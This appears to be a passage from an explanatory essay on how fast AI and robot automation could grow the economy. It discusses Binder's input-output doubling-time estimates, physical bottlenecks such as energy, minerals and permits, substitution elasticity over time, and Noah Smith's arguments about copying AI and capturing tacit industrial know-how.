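Binder's estimate uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An entry might show how much electricity, ore and machinery it takes to make a dollar's worth of aluminum. Binder adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then replaces workers with robots and computer chips. He uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which every part of the system could grow together.

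As a simplified example, suppose $100 of equipment can produce $80 of new equipment in a year, and $10 of the old equipment wears out. The stock grows by 70 percent a year if the owners reinvest everything, and by 30 percent if they consume half of what they produce. In the real calculation, the industry that reproduces itself most slowly limits how fast the others can grow.

Binder assumes American production methods from 2017 and no new inventions. The table gives results from his article and the series of posts it is based on, which begins with *The AI industrial explosion part 1*.

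| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Equipment runs as many hours as now | about 15 months |
| Equipment runs as hard as in a national emergency | about 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, with present running hours | just over 2 years |
| People consume half of the output | 20 months |
| Clean electricity replaces fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
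| Producers choose faster methods | 4 to 8 months |

The last estimate comes from *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, which assumes producers can build cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and use the best methods from any year since 1947. The series also cites similar results from other work that assumes full automation, including a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar at the research organization Forethought.

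These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the present economy lacks. It has plenty of restaurants and offices but few machines for making robots. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in two. Kording and Marinescu's picture would still be roughly right in those early years, because AI that doubled every six months would grow about 250-fold while electricity generation doubled once.

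### What could slow the expansion

The main weakness of these estimates is the assumption that machines can do almost all industrial work. Binder's series treats slow-growth forecasts as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen. Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), was reposted with a note objecting that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation is useful for showing that the existing supply chain could reproduce itself within a year or two once robots can replace workers, but it cannot show when that will happen.

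Binder replies to one version of the objection by supposing that people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years, after which the remaining task would limit everything else. His reply holds only if the freed workers can learn the task and are willing to do it.

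*The AI industrial explosion part 4* argues that energy is the tightest physical limit with current technology, because power equipment takes the longest to produce enough to replace itself. The total supply of energy is less of a problem than how quickly people can build panels, batteries and power lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the solar energy falling on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would support 100 times today's energy use.

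Mineral depletion would slow growth only slightly, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Binder estimates that as the best deposits ran out, mining metals such as copper and nickel would take two to three times as much equipment per ton, which would add only about a week to a doubling time of 11 months. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large by present methods would use up most of the remaining reserves.

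Construction takes time however many robots are available. Most factories take one to two years to build, and Tesla's Shanghai plant, among the fastest, took 168 days. Delays sacrifice more output in a fast-growing economy, because equipment tied up in an unfinished building could have been making more equipment. Even after allowing for these delays, Binder estimates a doubling time of well under two years. Advanced chip plants may be harder to replicate. When a reader raised this, Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment required, but said he had not investigated the question in detail.

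MacAskill and Moorhouse leave permits out of their estimate, though permits could add years to construction. They argue that a country that waived permits would soon have most of the world's industry, so others would feel strong pressure to follow. Binder makes a similar argument about regulation in general. Countries would feel this pressure, but many rich ones have restricted housing and nuclear power for decades despite large rewards for building more. An explosion may need only one large country to allow it, though that country would also need the mines, chip plants and trade to support it.

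Another reader asked who would buy the output of an economy that kept doubling. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand could therefore absorb a little over three doublings, if people without jobs had the income to buy what the machines made. Beyond that, growth would have to come from new kinds of goods, from armaments, or from machines built mainly to make more machines.

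Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Most would lower the growth rate or delay the acceleration. Only a lasting gap in what machines can do, or a lasting decision to stop, would keep physical growth near 3.4 percent a year, the average for American capital input since 1987.

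### Replacing the physical input

Sometimes people can do without the physical input. Suppose a sales representative works 40 hours a week and each customer visit takes 8 hours, including travel, so she can make five visits. AI can plan her route and prepare her questions, but it cannot get her to many more customers. If she switches to one-hour video calls, and two calls are worth as much as one visit, she can do the equivalent of 20 visits.

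The calls raise the ceiling fourfold, even though transport has not improved. A ceiling remains because she still has only 40 hours and the customers' time is limited too. It would disappear only if customers agreed to deal with an AI and the AI could also arrange everything that followed, including delivering the goods.

The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. With σ at 0.6 and physical inputs earning half of income, the ceiling is 2.8 times present output. If half of that physical work became virtual at the same cost, and σ for the rest stayed at 0.6, physical inputs would earn a quarter of income and the ceiling would rise to 8 times present output.

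How much work could move online is uncertain. Kording and Marinescu cite a finding that 60 percent of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic. They also cite findings that students learned less during school closures and that American school districts did significantly worse with virtual lessons. Schools had only weeks to prepare, so these results are better evidence about emergency teaching than about what a well-designed online school could achieve after years of practice. But they do show that moving an activity online can fail to fully replace the in-person version.

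### Why replacement gets easier with time

Substitution is usually easier over decades than over months, because much of the choice comes when people replace equipment. If fuel becomes expensive, a driver can skip a few trips this month. Over 15 years, she can buy a more efficient car or move closer to work, and her city can build a railway. A rough way to express this is:

σ after some years ≈ short-run σ + (long-run σ − short-run σ) × share of equipment replaced

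Suppose σ is 0.3 with existing equipment and 0.9 with new equipment, and firms replace 5 percent of the old equipment each year. Then σ would be 0.33 after one year, 0.54 after ten and 0.77 after thirty. If physical inputs earn half of income, the ceilings on output at those points would be 1.4, 2.3 and about 10 times its present level. A researcher who measured substitution over only one year could measure it correctly and still greatly underestimate the long-run ceiling.

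This pattern has exceptions. Office work moved online within weeks during the pandemic, though much of it later moved back. Many offices already had laptops and internet connections, so people mostly had to change their habits. Replacing a steel mill takes longer, even when everyone agrees on the replacement.

Scarcity also affects what people invent. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The CES function shows how strong that incentive could become. In the mathematics section's example, after intelligence has increased tenfold, another 1 percent adds only 0.18 percent to output, whereas making the physical input go 1 percent further would add 0.82 percent. A company with many AI researchers would do well to have them look for ways to get more out of the materials, machines and energy it was short of.

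Inventors can loosen a physical limit by improving either the scarce input or a plentiful alternative, which attracts them because it offers a bigger market. Daron Acemoglu showed in 2002 that the incentive to improve the scarce input is stronger when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is below 1. When σ is well above 1, inventors tend to improve the alternative instead. W. Walker Hanlon found that British inventors patented many more machines for preparing Indian cotton when the American Civil War cut British mills off from most of their American cotton.

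Invention cannot solve every shortage. Motors can use aluminum wire instead of copper if they are about 1.3 times as large, according to Binder's series, and most factories could accept the larger size. But a better design cannot add land to the center of a city, and the best open wind turbines are already near their physical limit. Abundant intelligence will probably lead to substitutes for many inputs, leaving growth limited by the inputs that have no good substitute.

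### Gains without cleverer AI

The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that AI could raise output a great deal even if it never became much smarter than people. One reason is that anyone with enough money can build another data center and run more copies of an AI, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling. Copies can also control robots too small to carry a brain of their own. Smith imagines a robot the size of an ant controlled by a data center the size of a football field.

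Copying an AI does not by itself avoid saturation, because a factory with one idle robot arm has little use for a million extra copies. Copying matters more when the physical input grows too. If a country could build robots but had nobody to direct them, AI copies would direct the new robots, and output could grow as fast as the number of robots.

Smith also expects AI to capture know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among the employees. Similar know-how, built up over four decades, lets Chinese companies refine rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, more cheaply than anyone else.

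He suggests that American refiners could record their workers with smart glasses and gloves, add sensors throughout the plant, and have AI look for small improvements. The AI would need to handle huge amounts of data quickly, but would not have to be smarter than a good engineer. He makes a similar point about the "cloud laws" from the section on research, which AI might use because it can consider so much data at once.

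If a refinery gets 60 tons from equipment that would yield 100 tons in the best plant, copying the best plant's methods would raise its output by two-thirds. This gain needs hardly any new equipment, so it could come much sooner than a robot workforce. Once the refinery had caught up, it would be closer to the limit of its equipment and would have to discover improvements instead of copying them. Smith imagines companies improving their processes five times as fast as today, but he offers no measurements to support that figure. AI could propose a thousand small changes in an afternoon, but the refinery would still have to run batches to find out which ones worked.
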